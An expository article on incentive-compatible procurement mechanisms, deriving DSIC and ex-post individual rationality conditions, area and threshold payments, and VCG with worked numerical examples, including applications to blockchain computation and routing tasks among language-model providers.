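# Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility and ex-post individual rationality when agents have private costs

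## Private costs, payments and the two requirements

Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) and ex-post individual rationality (ex-post IR) are two requirements on the rules by which a buyer assigns work and pays for it. They matter when the people or firms who could do the work know what it would cost them and the buyer does not. A city that needs a bridge repaired, or a company that wants to rent computing capacity, has to ask for costs and may get inflated answers. DSIC requires that no participant can ever gain by misstating its cost, and ex-post IR requires that no participant who states its cost honestly ever loses money. Both requirements come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs the rules of auctions and markets. Computer scientists took up the subject around 2000, when *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) applied it to networks whose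 parts belong to different owners.

### The model

There are $n$ agents who might do some of the work. Agent $i$ bears a cost $c_i$ for each unit of work it does, and only agent $i$ knows $c_i$. It sends the buyer a report $b_i$, which may or may not equal $c_i$. A mechanism consists of two functions of the reports, both public before anyone reports. The allocation rule $x$ fixes how much work each agent gets, $x_i(b)$, and the payment rule $p$ fixes how much money each agent gets, $p_i(b)$. Agent $i$'s profit is its payment minus its cost:

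$$p_i(b) - c_i\,x_i(b).$$

The report $b_i$ affects both the work agent $i$ is assigned and the payment it receives, but the agent bears its true cost $c_i$ for that work whatever it reports.

That formula assumes that each agent cares only about its own profit and that no agent's cost depends on what another agent knows. Archer (2004), in *Mechanisms for Discrete Optimization with Rational Agents*, gives the sale of an oil field as a case outside the model, because one bidder's beliefs about the oil underground would change what the field is worth to another. Archer also treats every auction as a one-off. Neither the agents nor the buyer needs any beliefs about which costs are likely, because the definitions below must hold for all possible costs.

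A buyer needs one job done, and three suppliers can do it: A at a cost of 10, B at 14 and C at 20. Each supplier reports a cost, and the buyer gives the job to the supplier with the lowest report and pays it the second-lowest report. If all three are honest, A does the job, receives 14 and makes a profit of 4, while B and C receive nothing and spend nothing. A's profit is its information rent, which the buyer pays because it doesn't know A's cost.

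### The two definitions

Write $b_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except agent $i$. A mechanism is DSIC if

$$p_i(c_i, b_{-i}) - c_i\,x_i(c_i, b_{-i}) \;\ge\; p_i(b_i, b_{-i}) - c_i\,x_i(b_i, b_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, every true cost $c_i$, every alternative report $b_i$ and every $b_{-i}$. On the left is the agent's profit when it reports its true cost, and on the right its profit when it reports something else. A mechanism is ex-post IR if the left-hand side is never negative:

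$$p_i(c_i, b_{-i}) - c_i\,x_i(c_i, b_{-i}) \;\ge\; 0$$

for every agent $i$, every true cost $c_i$ and every $b_{-i}$. Eden, Goldner and colleagues (2026), in *From Welfare to Utility*, use the same pair of conditions for a buyer of computing services on a fixed budget, and they call a mechanism that meets both "DSIC-IR".

The words "every $b_{-i}$" carry most of the weight. The other agents need not be honest, or even sensible. B may have misplaced a decimal point, or may be trying to ruin A; honesty still has to be A's best choice, and it still has to leave A without a loss. A choice that is best whatever the others do is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. "Ex post" means after all the reports are in, so a loss in one unlucky case breaks the requirement even if the agent would come out ahead on average. (Weaker versions of both requirements do average over the other agents' likely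 costs.)

The DSIC inequality is weak ($\ge$), so a lie may leave an agent exactly as well off as the truth, but never better off.

### Checking the second-lowest-price rule

In the example, A wins with any report below 14, and the buyer pays it B's 14. If A reports more than 14, it loses the job and its profit of 4. B can win only by reporting less than A's 10, and it would then receive 10 for work that costs it 14. C would lose 10 by doing the same. So no agent gains by lying when the others are honest.

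This does not yet establish DSIC, which must hold whatever the others report. The table gives A's profit, at its true cost of 10, for four reports by A and three values of the lowest rival report.

| A's report | Lowest rival report 14 | Lowest rival report 11 | Lowest rival report 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 10 (the truth) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No entry in any column beats the honest one. The same reasoning applies to any agent with cost $c$ whose lowest rival report is $h$. If $h$ is above $c$, an honest report wins the job and earns $h - c$. Any other report below $h$ earns the same, and any report above $h$ earns nothing. If $h$ is below $c$, an honest report loses the job and earns nothing, as does any other report above $h$, while any report below $h$ wins the job at a loss of $c - h$. If $h$ equals $c$, every report earns zero. A report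 that ties with $h$ leads to one of these outcomes, however the buyer breaks the tie. An honest agent therefore never loses money, so ex-post IR also holds.

This works because A's report determines whether A gets the job but doesn't affect the price. Archer proves that in every DSIC mechanism, if two reports by the same agent lead to the same allocation while the other reports stay unchanged, they must bring the same payment. Otherwise the agent would always send the report that paid more. The general payment formula for agents with one private cost builds on this result.

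Archer also points out that truthful reporting is the only dominant strategy in this auction. If A reports 12, its profit is unchanged when B reports 14, but it loses a profit of 1 when a rival reports 11. Reporting 7 also makes no difference until a rival reports 8, when A wins at a loss of 2. Every false report lowers A's profit for some set of rival reports, and a supplier who cannot see those reports has no reason to misreport.

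William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) gave the argument above and recommended that contracts awarded by sealed bid be priced at the second-best bid. Vickrey also worked out payments for suppliers who report whole cost schedules, but doubted that the public expense could ever be justified. He was the first to analyse the second-price rule, but it was already in use. Lucking-Reiley's *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (2000) traced it to an 1893 sale of postage stamps in Northampton, Massachusetts.

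### Neither requirement implies the other

Whatever the other agents report, DSIC requires that an agent earn at least as much profit by reporting its true cost as by reporting any other cost, and ex-post IR requires that this honest profit be at least zero. A mechanism can easily meet one requirement and fail the other.

Suppose the buyer pays the winner its own bid, as buyers do in most tenders. An honest winner then breaks even and an honest loser gets nothing, so ex-post IR holds. DSIC fails because, against honest rivals, A can report 13 and make 3. A's best report depends on B's, since a report of 13 loses the job if B reports 12, so A has to guess. If A expects B to report 17 and reports 16, but B reports 15, the job goes to B at a true cost of 14, when A could have done it for 10. This wastes four units of effort as well as the buyer's money.

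Suppose the buyer keeps the second-lowest-price rule but charges every supplier an entry fee of 5, win or lose. The fee does not depend on what the supplier reports, so it lowers every number in the table above by 5 and leaves their order unchanged. The mechanism is still DSIC, but it is not ex-post IR. A, which reports honestly and wins, receives 14, pays the fee of 5 and bears a cost of 10, so it ends with −1. B and C end with −5 each. In general, a DSIC mechanism remains DSIC if the buyer changes an agent's payment by any amount that does not depend on that agent's own report. Archer shows that in an auction where an agent either gets the job or does not, ex-post IR holds only if the payment to a losing agent is not negative.

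A DSIC rule can still lose truthful suppliers money. DSIC requires only that a truthful report do at least as well as any other report, and staying out is not a report. Suppliers who expect the fee and are free to stay out might well do so. Ex-post IR rules out losses for truthful suppliers, which is why Archer calls it voluntary participation.

A rule can also fail both requirements. If the buyer pays the lowest bidder half its bid, an honest A receives 5 for a job that costs it 10. A can cut its loss to 3.5 by reporting 13, or avoid a loss by reporting 15, so that B gets the job.

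### What the requirements leave open

Ex-post IR rules out losses only for agents who report their true costs. If B reports 9 to undercut A, it gets the job, is paid 10 and loses 4, but the mechanism is still ex-post IR.

The cost in the formula is the cost of doing the work, excluding the expense of estimating that cost or writing the tender. If each supplier spends 1 on its bid, B and C lose 1, although their payoff in the model is zero. If A had to spend 5 on a site survey, its profit of 4 would not cover it. Vickrey's analysis leaves out such expenses, apart from a remark that second-price bidders save something because they no longer need to study their rivals. Neither requirement obliges the buyer to refund bidding expenses.

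The two definitions also don't rule out collusion, because both consider one agent at a time. Suppose A persuades B to report 20 instead of 14. B loses nothing, since it would not have won, and A's payment rises from 14 to 20. The two can split the extra 6, which the buyer pays. Ruling out such agreements takes a stronger requirement than DSIC.

The two requirements also do not limit how much the buyer pays. Archer gives the case of a lowest bid of 1 and a second-lowest of 100, where the buyer pays a hundred times what the winner asked. The premium is small when competitors are close, as A and B are, but that is due to the competition rather than the two requirements. The requirements do not guarantee that the job gets done either. If a buyer ignores B and C and makes A a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 12, the mechanism is both DSIC and ex-post IR. But if A's cost turns out to be 13, the job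 stays undone, although another supplier might have done it for less.

Everything above assumes that the buyer follows the published rule. A dishonest buyer who opens the envelopes and sees A's bid of 10 could invent a rival bid of 10.5 and save 3.5. Lucking-Reiley found that stamp collectors feared the reverse, that an auctioneer would invent a high rival bid to raise the price they paid. They had some reason to worry. One former auctioneer admitted having charged a trusting customer his full bids, against the firm's own terms, because a bank loan was due the next day, though he redid the invoices after his wife objected. Vickrey had foreseen the problem and suggested that a trustworthy third party collect and certify all the bids before the auctioneer saw them.

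### The revelation principle

So far every mechanism has asked the agents for their costs directly. A buyer could instead use another procedure, such as haggling in rounds or lowering the price until only one supplier remains. The revelation principle shows that any result such a procedure achieves in dominant strategies, the buyer can also achieve by asking the agents for their costs.

The proof starts with any mechanism in which each agent has a dominant strategy, meaning a plan that is best for it at each possible cost whatever the others do. A second mechanism can ask agents for their costs and carry out each agent's plan for the cost it reports. Lying to the second mechanism has the same effect as following the plan for a different cost in the first, which can't make the agent better off. The second mechanism is therefore DSIC, with the same allocation and payments as the first. It is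 also ex-post IR if agents who followed their plans in the first never made a loss.

In the example, the buyer might start at a price of 30 and lower it until only one supplier is still willing to do the job. Each supplier's best plan is to stay in until the price reaches its cost, so C leaves at 20, B leaves at 14, and A gets the job and is paid 14. A buyer who collects honest costs and simulates this countdown gets the same result, and the simulated version is the second-lowest-price rule.

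The Nobel Prize website's *Popular information* on mechanism design credits Gibbard with the first version of the principle, which came from work on voting, where honesty is much harder to secure. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that when chance plays no part, only trivial procedures can give every participant a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* explains that payments can avoid this problem because they let a designer offset one outcome against another in a common unit. The suppliers in the example all want money and differ only in what the job costs them, so their preferences are not arbitrary.

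Other formats can still be useful despite the principle. Nisan notes that a mechanism with several rounds can require much less communication or computation from participants, and Archer notes that a supplier may find it easier to answer "is your cost above 15?" than to state an exact cost. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, warned that the direct version may have additional equilibria in which agents do not tell the truth and the outcome is not the one the designer wanted. They added that economists commonly assume an agent will be truthful whenever telling the truth is among its best choices.

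Direct mechanisms are enough for determining what a buyer can achieve. If some procedure implements an allocation rule in dominant strategies, the buyer can also implement it by asking agents for their costs and paying them suitably. The remaining questions are which allocation rules have such payments and what the payments are.

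## Payments when each agent has one private cost

In the model above, an agent's cost is a private unit cost times the work it gets, and for such agents both questions have complete answers. In *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (2001), Archer and Tardos proved that an allocation rule has DSIC payments if and only if an agent can never get more work by reporting a higher cost, and they derived a formula for those payments. Their theorem allows any amount of work and any goal the buyer may have, such as finishing early rather than cheaply. Archer traces it to a more general 1971 result by the economist James Mirrlees, and auction theorists often call the payment formula Myerson's lemma, after a 1981 paper by Roger Myerson.

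In the proof, we consider one agent at a time and hold the other agents' reports fixed. The agent's work and payment then depend only on its own report $b$, so we write them as $x(b)$ and $p(b)$. The graph of $x(b)$ is the agent's workload curve. Because the other agents' reports are arbitrary, the result holds for every set of them.

Suppose a city wants three streets cleared of snow and gives each street to the lowest bidder. A contractor has the same cost for every street and reports one number. The lowest rival bid is 10 for the first street and 4 for each of the other two. The contractor gets three streets if it reports less than 4, one street if it reports between 4 and 10, and none if it reports more than 10. Its workload curve is a step function that drops at 4 and 10.

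### Why the workload curve cannot rise

Take two possible costs, $y < z$. Under a DSIC mechanism an agent with cost $y$ must not gain by reporting $z$, and an agent with cost $z$ must not gain by reporting $y$:

$$p(y) - y\,x(y) \ge p(z) - y\,x(z), \qquad p(z) - z\,x(z) \ge p(y) - z\,x(y).$$

Together the two inequalities trap the difference between the payments:

$$y\,[x(y) - x(z)] \;\le\; p(y) - p(z) \;\le\; z\,[x(y) - x(z)].$$

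Since $y < z$, the left end can be at most the right end only if $x(y) \ge x(z)$. The workload therefore cannot increase as the reported cost increases.

To see why, suppose that reporting $z$ brought one more unit of work than reporting $y$. The mechanism would have to pay at least $z$ for the extra unit, or an agent with cost $z$ would report $y$ to avoid it. It would also have to pay at most $y$, or an agent with cost $y$ would report $z$ to get it. No payment can meet both conditions, because $y < z$.

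### The payment formula

The same two inequalities also determine the payments. Let $u(c) = p(c) - c\,x(c)$ be the profit of an honest agent with cost $c$. In terms of profit, the inequalities become

$$(z - y)\,x(z) \;\le\; u(y) - u(z) \;\le\; (z - y)\,x(y).$$

An agent with the lower cost $y$ earns more than one with the higher cost $z$. The difference lies between the areas of two rectangles of width $z - y$, whose heights are the workloads at costs $y$ and $z$. The area under the workload curve from $y$ to $z$ also lies between these two areas.

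Now cut the interval from $y$ to $z$ into $n$ equal steps and apply the inequality to each step. When we add up the steps, the upper and lower bounds differ by only $(z-y)[x(y) - x(z)]/n$, which shrinks to nothing as $n$ grows. The difference in profit must therefore equal the area:

$$u(y) - u(z) = \int_y^z x(v)\,dv.$$

Write $k$ for the profit of an honest agent whose cost is zero. An honest agent with cost $c$ then earns $k$ minus the area under the curve from 0 to $c$, and the payment is

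$$p(b) = k + b\,x(b) - \int_0^b x(v)\,dv.$$

The number $k$ may depend on the other agents' reports but not on the agent's own. The buyer's allocation rule determines every part of the payment except $k$.

So far the argument shows that every DSIC mechanism has a non-rising curve and payments of this form. The converse is also true. If an agent with cost $c$ reports a higher number $b$, the formula gives

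$$\text{honest profit} - \text{profit from reporting } b = \int_c^b [x(v) - x(b)]\,dv,$$

which cannot be negative, because the curve never rises and so $x(v) \ge x(b)$ for every $v$ below $b$. If $b$ is below $c$, the difference is $\int_b^c [x(b) - x(v)]\,dv$, which cannot be negative either. In the snow example, a contractor with cost 2 who reports 5 loses two of its streets. It had been making a profit of 2 on each, so the lie costs it 4.

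### How ex-post IR fixes the remaining term

With $k = 0$, a contractor with cost 2 would receive nothing at all for clearing three streets, and would lose 6.

Ex-post IR requires that $k$ minus the area from 0 to $c$ be at least zero for every possible cost $c$. If costs have no upper limit, $k$ must be at least the whole area under the curve:

$$k \;\ge\; \int_0^\infty x(v)\,dv.$$

If that area is infinite, no number is large enough, and no payment rule meets both requirements. If it is finite, the buyer can set $k$ equal to it, and the payment becomes

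$$p(b) = b\,x(b) + \int_b^\infty x(v)\,dv.$$

This is the area payment. It covers the agent's reported cost and adds the area under the curve at costs above the report, which is an honest agent's information rent. Archer shows that no other payment meeting both requirements is ever lower. With a smaller $k$, an agent whose cost is high enough would lose money. The buyer can't lower $k$ only for agents with low costs, because $k$ does not depend on the report.

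At a cost of 2, the snow contractor receives 6 for its cost and 12 for the area above 2, for a total of 18, which is the whole area. Paying 10 for the first street and 4 for each of the others gives the same total. The two methods always agree, because an area payment pays the agent, for each unit of work, the highest cost it could have reported and still been given that unit.

When work is all or nothing, a non-rising curve equals 1 up to some threshold $T$ and 0 beyond it. An agent that reports $b$ and gets the job is paid $b + (T - b) = T$, called the threshold payment, and an agent that doesn't get the job is paid nothing. In the second-lowest-price rule, the threshold is the lowest rival report.

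An agent's threshold need not equal any agent's report. Archer and Tardos apply their theorem to a planner who decides which facilities to open, knowing the cost of transport to customers but not the cost of opening each site. Suppose warehouse A has a reported opening cost of 10 and transport costs of 5, while warehouse B has a reported opening cost of 12 and transport costs of 8. Opening both would cost more than opening either alone. The planner opens A because its total cost is 15, compared with 20 for B. A would still have been the better choice at any opening cost up to 15, so its owner receives 15. This is 3 more than B's reported cost because choosing A saves 3 on transport.

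Computing an area payment takes more work than computing the allocation, because the buyer needs the whole curve above the report, while the allocation uses only one point on it. In some problems the curve has an enormous number of steps. Archer suggests rounding every report up to the next power of $1 + \varepsilon$ before allocating the work. The curve still never rises, but it has far fewer steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and costs between 1 and 1,000, it has at most 695 steps, and in most problems the rounding makes the result at most 1% worse.

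### A rule whose workload curve rises

Many sensible allocation rules are not monotone. Suppose a buyer wants a batch of jobs finished early on machines with different owners. Only the owner knows a machine's speed, and the owner's cost equals the machine's running time, so the private cost per unit of work is 1 divided by the speed. One rule that fails here is a common greedy method that assigns jobs from largest to smallest, each to the machine that would finish it first.

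Archer and Tardos apply this method to three jobs, of sizes 2, $1+\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and two machines of nearly equal speed. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with speeds of 1.1 for the first machine and 1 for the second. The first machine gets the job of size 2 because it can finish it in 1.82, while the second would take 2. Both small jobs then go to the second machine. If the first owner reports a speed of 0.9 instead, the large job goes to the second machine and both small jobs go to the first. Raising the reported unit cost from 0.91 to 1.11 has therefore increased the first machine's work from 2 to 2.2.

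No payment makes truthful reporting optimal at both speeds. An owner whose speed is 0.9 needs at least 0.22 more in payment for the extra 0.2 units of work, or it would do better to report 1.1. But if the extra payment exceeds 0.18, an owner whose speed is 1.1 would do better to report 0.9.

Exact optimisation is not always compatible with truthful reports. Suppose some jobs are more urgent than others, and the buyer minimises the sum of finishing times weighted by urgency. Archer and Tardos consider a small urgent job and a larger, less urgent one on two machines of nearly equal speed. If the urgency gap is big enough, the best schedule puts the small job on the faster machine. An owner whose machine drops from slightly faster to slightly slower than the other therefore swaps the small job for the large one and gets more work. To get truthful reports in such cases, the buyer has to accept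 a worse schedule. The section on finishing tasks early discusses how much worse.

### A rule whose area is infinite

A rule can be monotone and still have no payments that satisfy ex-post IR. Archer and Tardos found this in the maximum-flow problem, where an operator wants to send as much traffic as possible across a network whose links belong to different owners. Only the owner of a link knows its capacity. The owner's cost is the traffic on the link divided by the capacity, so a full link costs its owner 1 and a half-full link costs 0.5. The private unit cost is 1 divided by the capacity, so an owner who reports a higher unit cost is reporting a smaller capacity.

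A network often has several maximum flows, and a careless choice among them could make the workload curve rise. Archer and Tardos number the links and choose the maximum flow that puts the least traffic on link 1, breaking ties by the least traffic on link 2, and so on. No owner then gets more traffic by reporting a smaller capacity.

The trouble comes from the bottleneck links. If the owner of one reports an even smaller capacity, the link is still part of the bottleneck, and a maximum flow has to fill it. The owner therefore carries $1/b$ units of traffic however high its report $b$ is, and the area under $1/b$ is infinite. The owner of a full link has a cost of 1 even if the link carries almost nothing, so it must receive at least 1. By the rectangle inequality above, an owner with twice the capacity must make at least 0.5 more profit, because it could claim to be the smaller owner and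 do the same work for half the cost. The same holds for each further doubling of capacity. Capacities can be arbitrarily small, so there are infinitely many doublings below any given link, and no finite profit is enough for its owner.

The operator can escape by ignoring the smallest links. If there are $m$ links and it discards those with a reported capacity below $\varepsilon/m$, the discarded links could have carried at most $\varepsilon$ together. The mechanism loses at most that much traffic, and every workload curve drops to zero at $b = m/\varepsilon$. The area payment for a link that carries $x$ units of traffic, where $x$ is at least $\varepsilon/m$, is then

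$$1 + \ln\frac{m\,x}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 10 links and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the operator pays the owner of a link that carries 1 unit 5.61, while the owner's cost is at most 1. If the operator wants to lose at most 0.01, the payment rises to 7.91. Each tenfold reduction in the allowed loss adds 2.30 to the payment for every such link.

A known upper limit on costs has the same effect on the area. If no agent's cost can exceed $\bar c$, ex-post IR only has to hold up to $\bar c$, and the integral in the area payment can stop there:

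$$p(b) = b\,x(b) + \int_b^{\bar c} x(v)\,dv.$$

This payment exists even if the agent still has work at $\bar c$. For example, an indispensable agent, one without whom the job cannot be done, has a workload curve that never falls to zero, so without a limit the area under it is infinite. With a limit of 30, a sole supplier of one job receives 30 whatever its cost.

The two repairs differ when an agent's cost is above the limit. If the buyer drops costly agents, such an agent gets no work and loses nothing, although the job may go undone if nobody else can do it. A buyer who relies on a known limit keeps assigning work up to that limit. If the belief behind the limit was wrong, an agent with a higher cost may get work at a price that doesn't cover that cost, which violates ex-post IR.

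### Sharing work in proportion

The finite-area test matters for a family of rules that Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, propose for blockchains. These networks buy computation from anyone who offers it, and they want several independent suppliers, because a sole supplier could fail or charge monopoly prices. The rule therefore gives every agent a share of the work, and larger shares to agents with lower reports:

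$$x_i(b) = \frac{b_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j b_j^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0 the shares become equal, and as it grows to infinity all the work goes to the agent with the lowest report. Garimidi and colleagues show that when agents report honestly, this rule's allocation is the only one that minimises $\sum_i c_i x_i^{1+1/\alpha}$, an adjusted total cost that gives larger shares more weight.

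Take two agents with costs 1 and 2, and let $\alpha = 2$. Their weights are $1$ and $1/4$, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The first agent's workload curve is $1/(1 + v^2/4)$, and its payment is

$$0.8 + \int_1^\infty \frac{dv}{1 + v^2/4} \approx 0.80 + 2.21 = 3.01.$$

For the second agent, the curve is $1/(1+v^2)$ and the payment is about $0.40 + 0.46 = 0.86$. The work costs the agents $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$ in total, and the buyer pays 3.88. Under the second-lowest-price rule, the first agent would do all the work at a cost of 1, and the buyer would pay 2.

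A second supplier adds 0.2 to the cost of the work but 1.88 to the buyer's total payment. The difference comes from the long tail of the workload curve. The first agent would still get a fifth of the work if it reported 4, and nearly 4% if it reported 10, and the buyer has to pay for each part of the work at the highest report at which the agent would keep it.

When $\alpha = 1$, the shares are two thirds and one third, but the area under the first agent's curve, $1/(1 + v/2)$, is infinite. Garimidi and colleagues define their rule for every $\alpha$ above 0 and let the payment integral run to infinity, but the integral is finite only when $\alpha$ is greater than 1. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, no payment rule meets both requirements unless costs are capped. The paper does propose a maximum bid, to limit what the buyer pays. The table gives the buyer's total payment for costs of 1 and 2 under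 various caps.

| Cap on costs | Total payment, α = 2 | Total payment, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.38 | 5.41 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 11.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 18.77 |
| None | 3.88 | No payment works |

When $\alpha$ is 2, the cap has little effect on the total payment once it is well above the actual costs. But when $\alpha$ is 1, each tenfold increase in the cap adds almost 7 to the total payment, although the work and the agents are the same. In that case, a buyer who sets a high cap because they are unsure how high costs could go pays much more.

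Garimidi and colleagues bound the wasted effort by proving that when $\alpha$ is at least 1, the work costs at most $1 + (n/\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$ times what the cheapest of $n$ agents would spend doing it alone. With two agents and $\alpha = 2$, the bound is 2, and the actual ratio in the example is 1.2.

DSIC doesn't stop an agent from entering under several names. If the agent with cost 2 registers twice and reports 2 both times, its combined share rises from a fifth to a third and its profit from 0.46 to 0.75, even though both reports are honest. The mechanism is safe only if the buyer can tell who the agents are, which buyers can't do on many blockchains.

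### Linked tasks: a workload that depends on the whole assignment

The theorem's condition concerns only how an agent's total work changes with its report, so the theorem also covers jobs in which one agent's work depends on what the others are doing. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs made up of linked tasks for large language models, such as planning a change to a program, editing the code and checking the result. Different companies run the models. Each task begins with reading text from earlier tasks. A provider that also did the earlier task can reuse much of its processing, while a new provider has to process the text from scratch. The amount of work a provider has therefore depends on who does the neighbouring tasks.

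The mechanism, called STAR, treats the amount of work as public. For every possible assignment $a$ of tasks to providers, a published formula gives provider $i$'s total work $w_i(a)$, which counts both the text it writes and the text it has to read. The provider privately knows only its cost per unit of work, which lies in a known range. STAR collects the reports and chooses the assignment that minimises

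$$\sum_j s_j(b_j)\,w_j(a),$$

where the score $s_j$ is a public function that never falls as the report rises. If the score is simply the report, the mechanism finds the cheapest assignment. STAR itself uses the provider's virtual cost, a score that lowers the user's expected payment, but the proof of DSIC is the same for any such score.

Suppose provider $i$ raises its report from $y$ to $z$ while the other reports stay the same. Let $a$ be the assignment STAR chooses at $y$ and $a'$ the one it chooses at $z$, and let $R(a)$ be the other providers' part of the sum. Each assignment is the best at its own report, so

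$$s_i(y)\,w_i(a) + R(a) \le s_i(y)\,w_i(a') + R(a'),$$
$$s_i(z)\,w_i(a') + R(a') \le s_i(z)\,w_i(a) + R(a).$$

When we add the two lines, the terms in $R$ cancel and leave

$$[s_i(z) - s_i(y)]\,[w_i(a') - w_i(a)] \le 0.$$

If the score went up, the provider's work cannot have gone up. If the score stayed the same, the two minimisation problems are identical, and STAR chooses the same assignment both times because it breaks ties in a fixed order that ignores the reports. The workload curve therefore never rises, even if one change of report moves several tasks. Because STAR also pays the area payment up to the top of the provider's cost range, it is DSIC and ex-post IR.

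Archer and Tardos had already used this kind of argument for any problem that minimises a sum of scores times workloads, plus public costs, over a fixed set of possible outcomes. The set must be fixed because the proof compares $a$ and $a'$ at both reports, so each outcome must be possible under either report. The argument fails for the maximum-flow problem, where an owner's report changes which flows are possible. The argument also needs an exact minimum, and Liu and colleagues note that an approximate version of STAR would need its own proof that workloads never rise.

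Suppose planning and checking each produce 1 unit of text, and editing produces 2. Each task passes 1.5 units of text to the next. Reading takes a third as much work as writing, and a provider that reuses its earlier processing saves nine tenths of that, as in the simulations by Liu and colleagues. Provider 1 can do all three tasks, while provider 2 can only edit. If provider 1 does everything, it has 4.1 units of work. If provider 2 edits, each provider has 2.5 units, because both have to read text from scratch.

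Provider 1 reports 4 and provider 2 reports 3.2, and each provider's score equals its report. Provider 2 is cheaper for editing alone, but the whole job costs 16.4 with provider 1 and 18 with both providers. Provider 1 therefore gets all three tasks, and would get them at any report up to 5. Above 5 it would still have 2.5 units of work, because nobody else can plan or check. If its cost cannot exceed 8, provider 1 receives 28, made up of 5 for each of the 1.6 units it could lose to provider 2 and 8 for each of the 2.5 units it cannot lose. Without a known limit on its cost, no finite payment could both keep its reports truthful and always cover its cost, as with the sole supplier above.

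The user can calculate provider 1's information rent without tracing the whole workload curve. As provider 1's report rises, the lowest total cost of the job rises at a rate equal to provider 1's current workload, so the area under the curve between two reports is the difference between the lowest total costs at those reports. Here the lowest total is 16.4 at a report of 4 and 28 at a report of 8, so the rent is 11.6. Liu and colleagues use this shortcut whenever the score is a straight-line function of the report, and it takes at most one extra optimisation for each provider that gets work. They also tested their software with 901 different reports for one provider. The workload never rose with the report, and none of the false reports they tried earned more than the truthful one.

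These results require each provider to have a single private number, but its cost need not be proportional to that number. In 2006, *A Sufficient Condition for Truthfulness with Single Parameter Agents*, by Andelman and Mansour, extended the theorem to cases such as a customer with a private deadline, who values a service by how long before the deadline it arrives. The paper replaces the workload with the rate at which an agent's cost for a given outcome rises with its private number. Roughly, a truthful payment rule exists if a lower report always leads to an outcome whose cost rises faster, and the payment is again the reported cost plus an area. When cost is a unit cost times the work, that rate is the workload, and the result is the theorem of Archer and Tardos.

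But if a STAR provider had one unit cost for planning and another for editing, it could misreport either or both, and no single workload curve could describe its choices.

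## Payments when an agent's costs differ from task to task

An agent may have a separate private cost $c_i(S)$ for every bundle $S$ of tasks, in which case it reports all of these costs. Doing two tasks together may cost more or less than doing them separately. An agent with no tasks has no cost.

If the buyer wants all the tasks done at the least total cost, a payment rule that meets both requirements exists. It carries the names of William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, or VCG for short. The buyer picks the allocation $a^*$ with the least total reported cost and pays agent $i$

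$$p_i(b) = C_{-i} - \sum_{j \ne i} b_j(a^*).$$

Here $b_j(a)$ is agent $j$'s reported cost for the tasks that allocation $a$ gives it, and $C_{-i}$ is the lowest total reported cost of completing all the tasks without agent $i$. The payment to agent $i$ equals its reported cost plus the amount by which including it lowers the total cost. For a single job, the winner is paid the second-lowest reported cost.

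### Why the VCG payment meets both requirements

Suppose agent $i$ has true costs $c_i$ and sends some report that leads to allocation $a$. Its profit is

$$C_{-i} - \Big[c_i(a) + \sum_{j\ne i} b_j(a)\Big].$$

Agent $i$'s report cannot change $C_{-i}$. The bracket is the total cost of $a$, computed from agent $i$'s true costs and the other agents' reports, so agent $i$ wants the allocation that minimises this total. If it reports its true costs, the buyer chooses that allocation. If it reports false costs, the buyer minimises a different total, and the resulting allocation is never better for the agent and may be worse. This holds whatever the other agents report, so the mechanism is DSIC.

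An honest agent $i$ earns a profit of $C_{-i} - C$, where $C$ and $C_{-i}$ are the least total costs with and without agent $i$. The buyer can assign agent $i$ no tasks, so every allocation possible without it is also possible with it, at the same cost. So $C \le C_{-i}$, the profit is never negative, and ex-post IR holds.

Both arguments need $C_{-i}$ to be a finite number, so the formula gives no payment for an indispensable agent.

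### Two tasks and three agents

A city wants a bridge and a road repaired. Repairing the bridge would cost agent A 10, and repairing the road would cost it 9. The same jobs would cost B 14 and 6, and C 20 and 8. For A and B, the cost of doing both jobs is the sum of the two. C's main expense is bringing its machines to the city, so it may be able to do both jobs for much less than 28. The table gives the VCG payments for three possible costs to C of doing both jobs.

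| C's cost for both jobs | Who works | A receives | B receives | C receives | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | A the bridge, B the road | 14 | 8 | 0 | 22 |
| 17 | A the bridge, B the road | 11 | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| 15 | C both | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

In the first row, costs are additive, so each winner receives the second-lowest report for its job, as if the city had held two separate auctions. In the second row, A and B still do the work at a total cost of 16, but without A the city could hire C for 17. B's part costs 6, so A receives 17 − 6 = 11. C's offer saves the buyer 4, even though C gets no work.

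When C's cost for both jobs is 15, it could lose money if the jobs were auctioned separately. To win both, C would have to bid below 10 for the bridge and below 6 for the road. If it won only the bridge, it would be paid at most 10 for work that costs it 20. VCG lets C report its cost for the bundle and doesn't hold it to that cost if it wins only one job.

### Which other allocation rules have payments

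Even when a buyer wants something other than the least total cost, an agent's payment in a DSIC mechanism depends only on the tasks it gets, once the other agents' reports are fixed. The agent therefore faces a price list with one price per bundle. Nisan shows that a mechanism is DSIC exactly when every agent faces such a list and always gets its most profitable bundle at those prices. In the second row of the table, A's price list is 11 for the bridge, 3 for the road and 17 for both. At A's true costs, these would give it profits of 1, −6 and −2, so A gets the bridge.

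Some allocation rules have no corresponding price list. Suppose a rule gives an agent the bridge when it reports costs of 10 for the bridge and 9 for the road, but gives it the road when it reports 8 for each. With the first pair of costs, the agent would choose the bridge only if it pays at least 1 more than the road, and with the second, it would choose the road only if the bridge pays no more than the road. No prices satisfy both conditions, because the rule moves the agent from the bridge to the road when the bridge becomes cheaper for it relative to the road.

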